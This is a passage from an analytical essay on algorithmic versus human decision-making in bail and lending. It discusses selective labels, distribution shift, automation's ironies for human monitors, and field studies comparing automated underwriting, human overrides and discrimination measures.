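A model can only predict an outcome that somebody recorded, but the people it replaces may have cared about something broader. Judges might worry most about violent crime, for example, and a model that predicted missed court dates better than they did would be better at a task they were not trying to do. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias.

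In the study's data, the risk of missing a court date was a fairly good stand-in for the risk of committing new crimes, because defendants who miss court dates are also more likely to reoffend. Ranking defendants by their risk of missing court would reduce rearrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3 per cent without any extra jailing. A model trained to predict those crimes directly would reduce them by 57.3 per cent, so using the stand-in would lose more than three-quarters of the possible reduction. Minority defendants would make up 90.1 per cent of the jail population under the missed-court ranking, compared with 88.9 per cent under the judges. A rule preventing any increase in that share would lead to almost no additional missed court dates.

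Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because its legal goal is unusually narrow. They warn against applying their conclusion to sentencing, where deterrence, retribution and remorse also matter but nobody has measured them. Courts nevertheless use predictions of reoffending in sentencing, as *Judging facts, judging norms* points out.

Judges could also have goals in bail hearings that left no trace in the data, such as letting a defendant keep a job. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for signs of this in a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which judges who received guidelines based on predicted risk changed their decisions. They argue that judges who were already pursuing their goals well would have ignored the guidelines. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommendations for leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 50 per cent in marginal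 cases. This suggests another possible reason for the change in Philadelphia. Judges may follow a recommendation because it reduces their share of the blame if a released defendant later commits a violent crime, even if they learn nothing from it about risk.

The recorded outcome may also misrepresent what it is meant to measure. Many risk scores for courts use arrests to represent crime. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that police may arrest people in one neighbourhood more often than people in another who behave the same way. A model fitted to arrests could then overstate the danger from people in heavily policed areas.

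Lenders usually use repayment as the measure of a good loan, so a loan counts as a success even if the customer repays it by skipping other bills or borrowing elsewhere. A model could therefore get better at predicting repayment while the lender makes more loans that leave people worse off. Some loan officers would approve those loans too, especially if they earned commission, but an officer who talks to the customer has a chance to find out that the loan would leave them worse off.

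### Records that contain only approved cases

Courts see how defendants behave after release only if judges release them, just as lenders see whether applicants repay only if they approve the loan. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem and illustrate it with gang tattoos. Suppose judges know that young defendants with a certain tattoo are dangerous and never release them, but the records don't mention tattoos. The young defendants they do release mostly behave well, so a model fitted to those defendants' records would rate all young defendants as fairly safe, including those with the tattoo.

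Something similar could happen with gaps in income like the electrician's. In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants with such a gap, loan officers ask each person about it and find that 60 had a temporary problem and 40 are losing customers for good. If given a loan, 5 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second would default. The officers lend only to the first group, of whom 3 default, so the lender's records show a default rate of 5 per cent for people with a gap. If a model fitted to those records replaces the officers and approves all 100 applicants, the lender should expect 3 + 16 = 19 defaults. The recorded rate was low because the officers asked about the gap and turned down the second group, which the model does not do. Testing the model on old loans would not reveal the problem, because officers had screened those borrowers too.

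Kleinberg and colleagues could partly avoid this problem. When the model recommends jailing somebody whom a judge released, the records show what that person did, and the comparison of lenient and strict judges relies on such cases. When the model recommends releasing somebody whom a judge jailed, the researchers have to guess what that person would have done. Their main simulation assumes that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. They also tried the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed a court date. The model still achieved 58.3 per cent of the original reduction in missed dates, or 44.2 per cent of the original reduction in jailing.

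This method needs many decision-makers who apply different standards to similar cases. The judges' inconsistency made their decisions worse, but it also allowed researchers to study them. A lender that replaces all its loan officers with one model loses that variation, and therefore loses an easy way to check whether the model's standard is right.

Selective labels also weaken some of the older evidence in favour of formulas. Kleinberg and colleagues say the early psychological studies largely ignored the problem. Dawes's Oregon students had all been admitted by the committee, so the correlation of 0.19 doesn't show how well the committee screened out weaker applicants.

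### When conditions change

Even a model fitted to complete records can fail after a distribution shift. The pattern in a lender's data has two parts,

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x),

where x is the facts about an applicant and y is whether the applicant repays. If p(x) changes, different kinds of people are applying, and the model may be unreliable for those who resemble few past borrowers. If p(y | x) changes, as it can in a shock like the COVID-19 pandemic, people with the same facts repay at a different rate than before. When builders stop paying their electricians, for instance, last year's income becomes a poorer guide to whether an electrician can repay, and the model gives it too much weight.

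A loan officer who hears about the builders can become more careful before anyone defaults. The model will stay the same until somebody changes it, and the defaults that would prompt a change may take months or years to appear. Officers can miss the signs too, and their experience also comes from the old conditions. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, a 2020 study of people who made forecasts with a model's help, concludes that algorithms do not necessarily beat people in deeply uncertain settings. It also finds that accurate forecasters tended to be good at telling when the model would help.

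Some models keep performing well for a while. Kleinberg and colleagues refitted their model using data from 2008 to 2012 and tested it on the first five months of 2013, when its advantage over the judges was at least as large as before. The result is reassuring about gradual change in one city, but it is weak evidence of how a credit model would perform in a recession.

### The hard cases left to people

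Kahneman and colleagues recommend that people monitor algorithms for changes in the cases they handle and override them when they are clearly wrong. Both tasks require someone who still knows how to do the original job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants with some examples from aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such people may become scarce.

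Bainbridge describes designers who regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them. The designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. Usually the operator has to watch the system and take over if something goes wrong. But skills fade without practice, and the operator no longer does the routine work that provided it. Takeovers also tend to happen in abnormal conditions, so an operator who is out of practice needs more skill than usual.

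Knowledge fades in a similar way. Bainbridge argues that people develop a working understanding of a process only by using it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. The operators supervising automated plants at the time had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that later generations would lack their skills. If Bainbridge is right, a firm could automate successfully for years and run into trouble only when its experienced staff retired.

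Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A credit analyst who sees only the applications that a system refers to them has no such feel for this month's ordinary applicants, and may struggle to tell whether a file is unusual or all files now look like that.

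Monitoring is difficult even for an attentive operator. A firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". If a person can't follow the computer's methods or keep up with its speed, the operator can judge only whether a decision seems acceptable overall.

Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator, though simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Similarly, a lender could have analysts decide a sample of ordinary applications without seeing the score. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

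Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument that draws on studies of operators, and some of it fits lending badly. An analyst can take an hour over a difficult mortgage, whereas a pilot may have only seconds. Loan officers may also have less skill to lose. Kahneman and colleagues point out that people become highly skilled when feedback is quick and clear. Feedback on loans is slow and unclear, so officers may never have been very good at estimating the odds of default. They could more plausibly lose the skill of knowing which questions to ask about a gap in somebody's income, which they can learn because the answers come straight away.

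### An example with 1,000 applications

An invented example shows how some of these effects combine. A lender receives 1,000 applications, 950 ordinary and 50 unusual. The machine is wrong in 8 per cent of ordinary cases and 50 per cent of unusual ones. A person is wrong in 10 per cent of ordinary cases and 20 per cent of unusual ones.

| Who decides | Errors, ordinary cases | Errors, unusual cases | Total |
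|---|---|---|---|
| Machine decides everything | 76 | 25 | 101 |
| Person decides everything | 95 | 10 | 105 |
| Person decides all unusual cases, machine the rest | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Person decides half the unusual cases, machine the rest | 76 | 17.5 | 93.5 |

A lender that compared only the first two totals would choose the machine, and errors in unusual cases would rise from 10 to 25. Sending every unusual case to a person gives the best result, but the lender has to recognise those cases first. If it recognises only half, the machine decides the other 25 and gets 12.5 of them wrong on average.

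Now suppose a shock makes 300 of the 1,000 cases unusual. The machine makes 56 + 150 = 206 errors and the person makes 70 + 60 = 130. If u is the share of unusual cases, the two are equally accurate when

0.08(1 − u) + 0.5u = 0.10(1 − u) + 0.2u,

which gives u = 0.0625. The machine is ahead only while there are fewer than 62.5 unusual cases in every 1,000, and the lender started with 50. A small change in the mix of applicants would be enough to reverse the ranking.

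The result depends most on the gap between the machine's error rate and the person's in unusual cases. Here the machine's rate is 30 percentage points higher, so each unusual case sent to a person prevents 0.3 errors on average. If analysts lose practice and their error rate in these cases rises from 20 to 35 per cent, sending them every unusual case gives 93.5 errors, as many as when skilled analysts see only half. If their error rate reaches 50 per cent, referral has no benefit. Real reviewers may or may not have the advantage assumed in this example. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, note that it is unclear whether overrides add useful private information or reintroduce human mistakes.

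The lender could catch more unusual cases by referring files more freely. Sending a person 100 ordinary applications along with all 50 unusual ones would add only 2 errors, for a total of 88, but the person would have to review 150 files instead of the 25 in the last row of the table. The shock creates a similar problem, because the 20 per cent error rate depends on every file getting the same care, and a department with enough staff for 50 referrals could not give that care to 300.

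The totals also treat all errors as equally serious. If a mistake in an unusual case does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a mistake in an ordinary one, the person does better than the machine even before the shock. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 774 uses of AI, argues that harm often arises when a task needs better performance than a model can realistically achieve. It notes that a moderately accurate transcript is good enough for a voicemail but not for a court case. By the same reasoning, a 50 per cent error rate might be tolerable for deciding who receives a loan advertisement, but not for deciding who gets the loan.

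A real lender can't count the good borrowers it refused, so it could easily be wrong about whether the machine or the person makes fewer mistakes.

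## Field studies that compare automated with human lending decisions

Some lenders use software and human underwriters side by side, which lets researchers compare the two on real loans. They usually measure profit and default, which mainly reflect the lender's results and are poor measures of harm to borrowers.

### A randomised experiment in car loans

The best evidence comes from a large US company that finances cars for people with poor credit records. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, report that automated underwriting led to 10.2 per cent higher loan profits and 6.8 per cent lower default rates than human underwriting.

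The company reaches car buyers through dealers. A dealer sends the buyer's application to several lenders, which bid for the loan, and the dealer takes the most profitable bid the buyer will accept. Human underwriters used to decide whether to bid and at what interest rate. Around the start of 2013, the company introduced a system that could make both decisions, and began assigning each application at random to the system or to a person. Neither the dealers nor the buyers knew about this. Without random assignment, the system would probably have received the easier cases, which would have inflated its results.

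The July 2020 working paper refers to 140,000 randomly assigned applications, but a 2021 presentation by Jansen and colleagues shows that the company randomised about 2 million applications, which resulted in 140,000 loans. The experiment therefore compares two ways of choosing and pricing loans, but it can't show whether the applicants each method rejected would have repaid.

The researchers measured profit as

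profit ratio = (value of payments + value recovered after default − cost of the loan) / cost of the loan,

with future money discounted to its value on the day of the loan. The main results appear in an early version of the paper, *Human vs. Machine* (2020).

| Measure | Human underwriters | Difference for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Profit ratio | 26.4% | +2.7 percentage points |
| Interest rate | 18.7% | +0.44 percentage points |
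| Share of loans that default | 23.7% | −1.6 percentage points |
| Time from sale to funding | 11.7 days | −0.5 days |

The headline percentages are relative, so 10.2 per cent is 2.7 divided by 26.4. Many of the loans were still running when the data ended in July 2019, so the researchers had to estimate their remaining payments. These estimates don't seem to have affected the result much, since the machine's advantage was still 2.5 points among the about 19,000 loans old enough to have reached the end of their term.

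According to the online appendix to the published article, the machine was a fairly simple equation that combined facts about the loan, with weights from a regression. It was closer to a scorecard than to the complex models that Rudin criticises, so the experiment tests the effect of replacing human underwriters but provides little evidence about opacity. The underwriters also had limited discretion, because they followed guidelines that sorted applicants into risk tiers and set interest rates by tier. A borrower near the edge of a tier could therefore get the same rate as a much safer one. Some of the machine's advantage may come from replacing those tiers with a finer scale, which the company could also have given to its staff.

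### Conflicts of interest and limited attention

Jansen and colleagues think the underwriters did worse for two reasons, one of which is how the company paid them. Indarte (2021), in conference comments on *Rise of the Machines*, reports that they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly amount that depended on how the loans performed. Offering a low interest rate wins more contracts but makes each loan less profitable.

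The clearest sign of this conflict is how underwriters responded to a company rule about high-risk borrowers. If the loan was more than 125 per cent of the car's value, the underwriter needed an exception and had to charge more. Human underwriters' loans clustered just below that limit, but the machine's did not. Jansen and colleagues found that the machine's loans just below the limit were 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years than the underwriters' loans. They were also more profitable, by 7.5 points compared with 2.7 overall. Automating the decision removes the incentive to earn commission, but a company could also reduce this problem by changing how it pays underwriters.

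The other proposed reason is that people can't keep track of many facts at once. To test this, the researchers used more than 15 years of older loans to estimate how hard each new loan was to predict, which they called its complexity. The machine's lead grew with complexity, but a higher risk of default made little further difference to the lead once they accounted for complexity.

The machine's lead was also larger among borrowers with weaker credit, at 4.1 points in the lowest quarter of credit scores and 1.9 in the highest. According to the published abstract, people and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but these figures suggest the machine still had a small lead among the company's better borrowers.

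This is the reverse of the earlier invented example, in which people did better than the machine on unusual cases. If this company had automated its easy decisions and referred the difficult ones to staff, it would have given people the loans on which they did worst. However, a complex loan here is one that is hard to predict from recorded facts, whereas an application like the electrician's is hard because the explanation for her three bad months isn't in the records.

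Indarte questions whether the two causes are separate. Underwriters might find complex loans easier to adjust in order to win a contract, in which case the poor results on those loans would partly reflect how underwriters were paid. Indarte suggests checking whether the underwriters' decisions earned them more than the machine's would have. If so, they may have been good at a different task from the one the company wanted.

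The inconsistency that Kahneman calls noise seems to have played a smaller part. The interest rates people set were harder to predict from the loan's features than the machine's rates, but only by about 0.06 of a standard deviation.

It's also unclear how far the result applies to other kinds of lending. These underwriters worked with car dealers rather than buyers, so any soft information came from someone who wanted to sell a car. Indarte asks whether a machine would do worse in small-business lending, where soft information matters more. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (*The Value of Man in AI + Man*, 2025) found that loan officers increased profit more, relative to following an AI model's recommendations, when decisions used more soft information.

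### What the change meant for car buyers

Some of the company's gain from automation came from charging borrowers more. On the average loan of about $17,800 over 69 months, an extra 0.44 percentage points of interest costs the buyer about $4.50 a month, or roughly $300 over the term. About two-thirds of the rate difference remained when Jansen and colleagues compared similar borrowers, cars and loans, so riskier borrowers don't fully explain it.

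The machine's loans led to about 16 fewer defaults per 1,000, which is good for buyers as well. A borrower who defaults can lose the car, and if selling it doesn't cover the debt, the lender can sue for the rest and may be able to take it from the borrower's wages.

However, the machine and the underwriters lent to different kinds of people. *Human vs. Machine* reports that 53 per cent of the underwriters' loans went to former bankrupts, compared with 34 per cent of the machine's. If the assignment was random, this gap must come from whom each side accepted and what it charged. The appendix to the published article suggests that former bankrupts were not especially bad risks. Among people who got loans, those with a past bankruptcy were 6.3 percentage points less likely to default than those without one whose credit score and other recorded details were the same.

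So some former bankrupts who would have got a loan from an underwriter seem to have missed out when the machine handled their application. The experiment has no data on whether they borrowed elsewhere, on better or worse terms, or went without a car. Indarte also wanted data on rejected applicants for a more basic reason, to confirm that the two groups of applications had been alike to begin with.

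### Car loans before and after the start of COVID-19

The experiment ended before the pandemic, so it tested the machine only in fairly stable conditions. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) looks at what happened to automated car lending when conditions changed suddenly.

US lenders that publicly sell bonds backed by car loans must report details of every loan, including whether a person or a system approved it. Many refer only doubtful applications to an analyst, so directly comparing the two groups of loans would be unfair to the analysts.

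Khoei looked for credit scores at which the share of loans that the system approved without an analyst jumped. At Nissan's finance company, the share rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. At Volkswagen's, it rose by 20 percentage points at 660 and by 24 at 700. Someone with a score of 721 is much like someone with 719, but is more likely to get an automated decision. If default rates also jump at 720, beyond the gradual effect of a better score, automation may be a cause. Khoei compared the jumps in default for loans made before the pandemic began with those for loans made after.

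The sample contains 179,968 new-car loans made between 2018 and 2022 to people with scores near the three cut-offs. Khoei found no clear difference in default between automated and manual loans made before the pandemic. For loans made after it began, automated loans did worse relative to manual ones by 3.6 percentage points within 12 months, 9.1 within 24 and 14.3 within 36.

Khoei believes that analysts adapted faster than the models. Government aid and payment holidays had raised many people's credit scores without making them safer borrowers, and analysts could allow for that. They could also be careful with applicants from industries that were laying people off. The models could not be updated for these changes until new repayment data came in. As evidence, Khoei finds that borrowers' recorded characteristics changed little, but manual loans became smaller relative to automated ones and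 covered less of the car's value. The gap in defaults also narrowed within three years, as it would if lenders updated their models.

People should have this advantage after a distribution shift. However, Khoei's data contain decisions and outcomes but not the analysts' reasons, so the account of what they noticed is an inference.

### Why Khoei's estimates are probably too large

The estimated increases are many times the sample's average default rates.

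| Time since the loan | Average default rate | Estimated increase for automated loans |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.3% | 3.6 percentage points |
| 24 months | 1.4% | 9.1 percentage points |
| 36 months | 2.7% | 14.3 percentage points |

This isn't impossible, because the estimates apply only to borrowers who got an automated decision because they were just above a cut-off. But there were few such borrowers. When Khoei combined the lenders and adjusted for other factors, crossing a cut-off after the pandemic began raised the chance of automation by only 5.6 percentage points. The method divides the jump in defaults by the jump in automation, so an increase of 9.1 points reflects a difference of only about half a point between the two sides of the cut-off:

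0.5 / 0.056 ≈ 9.

Dividing by 0.056 also multiplies any error by about 18, and a general fall in defaults could have caused one. Among loans made before the pandemic, 1.8 per cent of those above the cut-offs defaulted within 24 months, compared with 2.5 per cent of those below. The average for the whole sample was 1.4 per cent, which implies that only about 0.6 per cent of the later loans defaulted.

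If automation had no effect and defaults fell by the same proportion on both sides, the gap between them would shrink from 0.7 percentage points to about 0.2. Khoei adjusts for credit scores but assumes that a difference in score has the same effect on defaults before and after the pandemic began. The equation could therefore count this half-point change as an effect of automation, and dividing it by 0.056 would give an increase of about 9 points.

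This rough calculation from rounded averages shows that an estimate as large as Khoei's could appear even if automation were harmless, though it doesn't show that automation was harmless. Other results from the same method are also hard to believe. They imply that, relative to manual loans, automated loans became nearly 70 per cent larger and their interest rates rose by 3.3 percentage points, in a sample where the average rate was 3.3 per cent.

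The estimates are imprecise too. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 36-month figure runs from about 2.5 to 26 percentage points, and the 12-month figure is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Both lenders belong to car makers, and the average credit score in the sample was 722, compared with about 530 in the randomised experiment. The study therefore can't show whether the machine in that experiment would still have outperformed people in a crisis.

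Khoei also used about 4.5 million loans to compare lenders that automate nearly everything with lenders that use both methods. Defaults at the automated lenders rose relative to the others by 1.2 percentage points within 12 months, 1.9 within 24 months and 2.6 within 36 months. These figures are more plausible and cover many more borrowers, including those with low incomes and weak credit, for whom the 12-month effect was larger.

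A general fall in defaults could also distort this comparison. Before the pandemic, 0.4 per cent of loans at the automated lenders defaulted within 12 months, compared with 2.5 per cent at the mixed ones. If both rates had halved, the automated lenders' rate would have fallen by 0.2 percentage points and the mixed lenders' by 1.25, so the automated lenders would seem to have done about one point worse. Khoei compares borrowers with similar incomes and credit scores in each quarter, which should remove some of this distortion but perhaps not all. The study gives some reason to think that automated lending coped worse with the pandemic, but it does not reliably measure how much worse.

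### Online lenders that stopped lending

Some automated lenders responded to the pandemic by making almost no new loans. In *Models behaving badly*, Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025) studied a website that connects small US businesses with dozens of online lenders. These lenders rely on statistical models and quantifiable information, and have no long relationship with the borrower.

In March 2020, small business loan applications to fintech lenders rose to more than twice their usual level, and the applicants' credit quality improved. But in the second half of the month, the number of loan offers fell to less than a tenth of its peak. An earlier version of the study, *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (2021, revised 2022), estimates that a typical applicant's chance of an offer fell from 48.2 to 14.4 per cent during March. The lenders answered applications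 at least as quickly as before, so they were not overwhelmed by paperwork.

Lenders mostly kept offering their usual terms until they suddenly stopped. A lender that could judge the new risks might have charged more instead, or favoured businesses that could stay open during a lockdown. Restaurants did lose more offers than other businesses, but that explained little of the overall fall in offers.

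The two versions of the study give different explanations for why lenders stopped making offers. The 2025 version says they probably realised that their models no longer fitted the conditions. The earlier version puts more weight on funding. Online lenders don't take deposits, so they depend on investors and credit lines, which can disappear when existing loans lose value. As evidence, it reports that lenders with the riskiest customers generally stopped first, while more cautious lenders kept making offers to applicants whom the others had turned down. Both groups saw the same applications, so uncertainty about the applicants couldn't easily explain the difference.

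A lender with risky customers might also have had more reason to distrust its model, so this evidence doesn't rule out the later explanation. Both problems may have contributed. The study is good evidence that this type of lending was fragile, but weaker evidence that the models were the cause.

Stopping lending may be the right decision for a lender that no longer trusts its model, but it harms businesses that needed credit and would have repaid it. Default rates don't capture this harm. Banks, which could also draw on soft information and established relationships, kept lending to small businesses. An online lender without underwriters had no similar way to keep lending while it repaired its model.

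### What repayment records can reveal about unequal treatment

Lenders can also use their own records to find harm to borrowers that total profit would hide. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (Coots, Nyarko and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 on a large US online platform that approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. The platform's model did not use race or gender, so any unequal treatment was probably unintended.

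These studies start from the idea that a lender that judges risk correctly should earn about the same return from each group of borrowers. If it earns more from one group, it has probably charged that group too much for the risk.

Suppose a lender wants to earn 8 per cent on one-year loans and recovers nothing from borrowers who default. If it expects 5 per cent of a group to default, it must charge 13.7 per cent interest, because 0.95 × 1.137 ≈ 1.08. If only 3 per cent actually default, it earns 0.97 × 1.137 − 1, or about 10.3 per cent. It could have charged that group 11.3 per cent and still earned 8 per cent.

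Comparing default rates alone would be less informative than comparing returns. A lender might approve everyone whose risk of default is below 10 per cent. If most approved people in one group have a risk of 2 per cent and most in another have a risk of 9 per cent, the groups' default rates will differ even though the lender applied the same rule correctly to both. If the lender sets interest rates according to risk, its returns on loans to the two groups should still be similar.

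For real loans with monthly payments, Coots and colleagues used the internal rate of return, which is the value of r that satisfies

L = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … + Cₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ.

L is the amount lent to a group, and each C is the group's repayment in a given month. The monthly rate was then converted into an annual one. The platform earned 9.1 per cent on loans to women and 8.3 per cent on loans to men. It earned 7.7 per cent on loans to Black borrowers, and between 8.3 and 8.8 per cent on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Women therefore seem to have paid too much for their level of risk, while Black borrowers paid relatively little for theirs.

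The platform did not share its risk scores, so the researchers built a similar model from the same information about applicants. Their model overestimated how often women would default and underestimated how often Black borrowers would. The platform's own interest rates suggested the same errors. Among people who paid the same rate, women defaulted slightly less often than men, and Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers.

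Coots and colleagues also tested two other explanations for the differences between groups. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, but this should have made loans to men and Black borrowers more profitable, since both groups had relatively high risk. These groups might also have been better at shopping around for cheap loans, but the differences remained in a simulation where every approved applicant accepted the first offer.

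This kind of error harms women who borrow but raises the lender's return on each loan, so a lender that looked only at total profit might never notice it. With Black borrowers, the error loses the lender money. Coots and colleagues describe it as a benefit to those borrowers, and it does lower the price they pay. But underestimating someone's risk can also mean giving them a loan they can't repay, and a low interest rate may not make up for the damage of a default.

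Including race and gender in the model would correct its estimates, but US fair lending law forbids this. The researchers estimate that the change would raise approval rates by 1.5 percentage points for women, but lower them by about 3 points for Black applicants and raise the average interest rate for Black borrowers by 0.8 points.

A regulator can run the test without understanding the model, using only the loan payments and some way to identify each group. Opacity is therefore much less of an obstacle than it is for someone reviewing a single refusal. In this case the platform had to estimate race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names, because lenders generally can't collect this information for such loans. The test also assumes that an unbiased lender would earn similar returns from each group after allowing for risk.

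Comparing returns can also miss serious discrimination. If a lender refused some minority applicants at random but offered fair terms to the rest, returns would look equal across groups, because the refused applicants would have no repayments to compare.

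## Field studies of loan officers and advisers who work with an algorithm

At the car lender that Jansen and colleagues studied, either a machine or a person handled each application. At many other lenders, a person sees the machine's recommendation and makes the final decision. The person improves the result only by changing the recommendation in the right cases. It is hard to test whether people do this, because once someone has changed a recommendation, nobody sees what would have happened if they had followed it.

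### Giving lenders more room to disagree

Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, avoided this problem by randomly giving some lenders more freedom than others. The lenders were suppliers that offer trade credit, meaning they deliver goods and let the customer pay later. They all used Credit2B, a service whose neural network predicts whether a business will pay on time. The service turns each prediction into a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit line.

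*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019), an earlier version of the study, covers 428 lenders with nearly 500,000 customers. At the end of November 2018, about half of the lenders got a slider on their screens that let them raise or lower the recommended credit line. Their instructions were to use it to apply their expertise and private information, and they did not know they were in an experiment.

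The slider mattered partly because moving it changed the Credit2B report itself. Most lenders used this report to document each approval, and some needed a senior manager's permission to depart from it, so changing the report let a lender's own decision satisfy the rules.

The other half of the lenders also used their own judgement. Across the sample, the amount lent differed from the recommendation by 62 per cent on average, so the experiment compares more discretion with less, rather than a person with a machine alone. Lenders with the slider increased their departures from the recommendation by 18 per cent more than the others did. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and did not lend more in total.

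Over the next two months, the lenders with the slider had a 13 per cent larger reduction in late payments. They also sent fewer debts to collection agencies. Their customers' average score from Experian, a separate credit bureau, rose by 2 to 3 points more on a 100-point scale.

The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts. For private companies with accounts, extra discretion made no clear difference, and Costello and colleagues infer that the machine was already picking up that kind of information.

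Results were worse for customers that several suppliers were competing for, who paid later when lenders had the slider. However, lenders with the slider had a 68 per cent larger increase in sales orders. A supplier may accept slower payment to win a sale, whereas the machine only predicts who will pay on time. The order figures cover each lender as a whole, so they can't show whether the late payers were the customers who ordered more.

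It is less clear that the lenders were using soft information. Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, points out that the extra departures were concentrated among newer customers, whom lenders have had little time to learn about. Sutherland suggests salience as another explanation, meaning that the slider may have worked partly by drawing attention to the credit line. Costello and colleagues had already argued that lenders investigate new customers closely, while the machine has few past transactions to learn from.

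A field experiment in another industry fits that second point. Kesavan and colleagues, cited in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* (2025), let staff at a US chain of car-parts shops adjust the forecasts behind its stock orders. Profits rose by 4.92 per cent on average, and products with little sales history were among those that benefited most. People may help most where the algorithm has little data, even if they have no special knowledge of the case.

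The trade-credit result is good evidence that some discretion can help, but it covers only two months. Its main measure counts payments that became up to 30 days late, a much milder outcome than a loss. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

### Better-aimed overrides

Suppose an algorithm makes 100 decisions to approve or refuse and gets 90 right. A reviewer who overrides 10 of them at random will correct one mistake on average and introduce nine, leaving 82 right. If the reviewer makes n overrides, and a share q of them fall on the algorithm's mistakes, the number of correct decisions changes by

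nq − n(1 − q) = n(2q − 1).

Overrides improve decisions only if more than half of them reverse wrong recommendations, and only a tenth of recommendations are wrong. Encouraging reviewers to disagree more often will make decisions worse unless they can tell which recommendations are wrong.

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw the algorithm's reasons or did not. In all four conditions, the combined decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone.

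In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu says the algorithm was already highly accurate, so the gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected it. Evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons did not override it substantially more often, but their overrides were more selective and more often right. They wrongly refused fewer good borrowers, and the number of approved borrowers who defaulted did not rise significantly. Lu doesn't say how large these changes were.

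The most useful warning sign was "algorithm self-contradiction", the researchers' term for reasons that don't seem to fit together or to fit the case. For example, an algorithm might recommend refusing the electrician while listing her savings and steady repayments as its main reasons. An evaluator can spot that mismatch without understanding the model. Evaluators who merely weighed the facts differently from the algorithm disagreed with it more often, but their disagreement did not improve the results.

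This use of explanations is more modest than the one Rudin criticises. The reasons don't have to describe the model completely, as long as they tend to look odd when the decision is wrong. But a mistaken refusal can also come with a reason that looks sensible, as "applied through a high-risk office" would in the earlier example of the reorganised office. An unreliable explanation method could also produce odd reasons for a sound decision and prompt a harmful override.

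In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang found a similar result in a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. Lu and Zhang believe the combination led evaluators to rethink their first judgement, which reduced gender bias and helped them find patterns they had overlooked. Explanations may also ease the problem of limited attention that Jansen and colleagues described, by showing reviewers where to look.

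More accurate review doesn't always benefit borrowers. LendingClub, a US platform for personal loans, randomly selected some applications for human review, even if they didn't otherwise need it. In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) found that, among borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles, those whose applications a person checked paid significantly higher interest rates. The reviewers' changes, combined with the algorithm's assessment, predicted default better than the assessment alone. High interest can itself cause default, so Woo and colleagues used a disruption to LendingClub's funding in 2016 to isolate this effect, and concluded that the reviewers had mainly recognised extra risk.

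They also think some increases were precautionary. A reviewer may get more blame for a default than for overcharging a borrower, so a reviewer who is in doubt is safer raising the rate. If so, some borrowers paid more only because the platform had picked them for a check.

### A lender that brought its loan officers back

Loan officers at a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang made its lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and a fully automated system replaced them in 2021. In mid-2023 the company hired experienced officers from other lenders to make the final decisions with the system's help. Chen and colleagues give two reasons why the company brought people back. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24 per cent, so the system could no longer make up for high risk by charging more. Stronger competition was also pushing the company to lend to a wider range of small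 businesses, for which soft information probably mattered more.

The AI uses boosted trees and more than 20,000 variables. It recommends whether to approve each application, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who talks online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and with the employee who took the application. The officer can change any part of the recommendation but must write down the reasons.

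Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers were much more generous than the AI.

| Average terms | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | ¥126,947 | ¥161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

The AI had recommended refusing 61 per cent of these borrowers. Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' decisions earned an average of ¥13,153 per loan, compared with ¥12,109 if the company had followed the AI. The officers' contribution averaged only 0.2 percentage points as a share of the money lent, and it varied widely from loan to loan. The officers reduced the profit in about 43 per cent of cases.

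The researchers compared loans made in different circumstances to find out when officers helped. The table shows how much higher or lower the officers' contribution was in each circumstance, in percentage points of the amount lent. The last two columns split the year at 1 July, when the company changed how it evaluated officers.

| Circumstance | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
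| Long written comments | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Comments on business prospects | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Comments on support from family | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Explanation of a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
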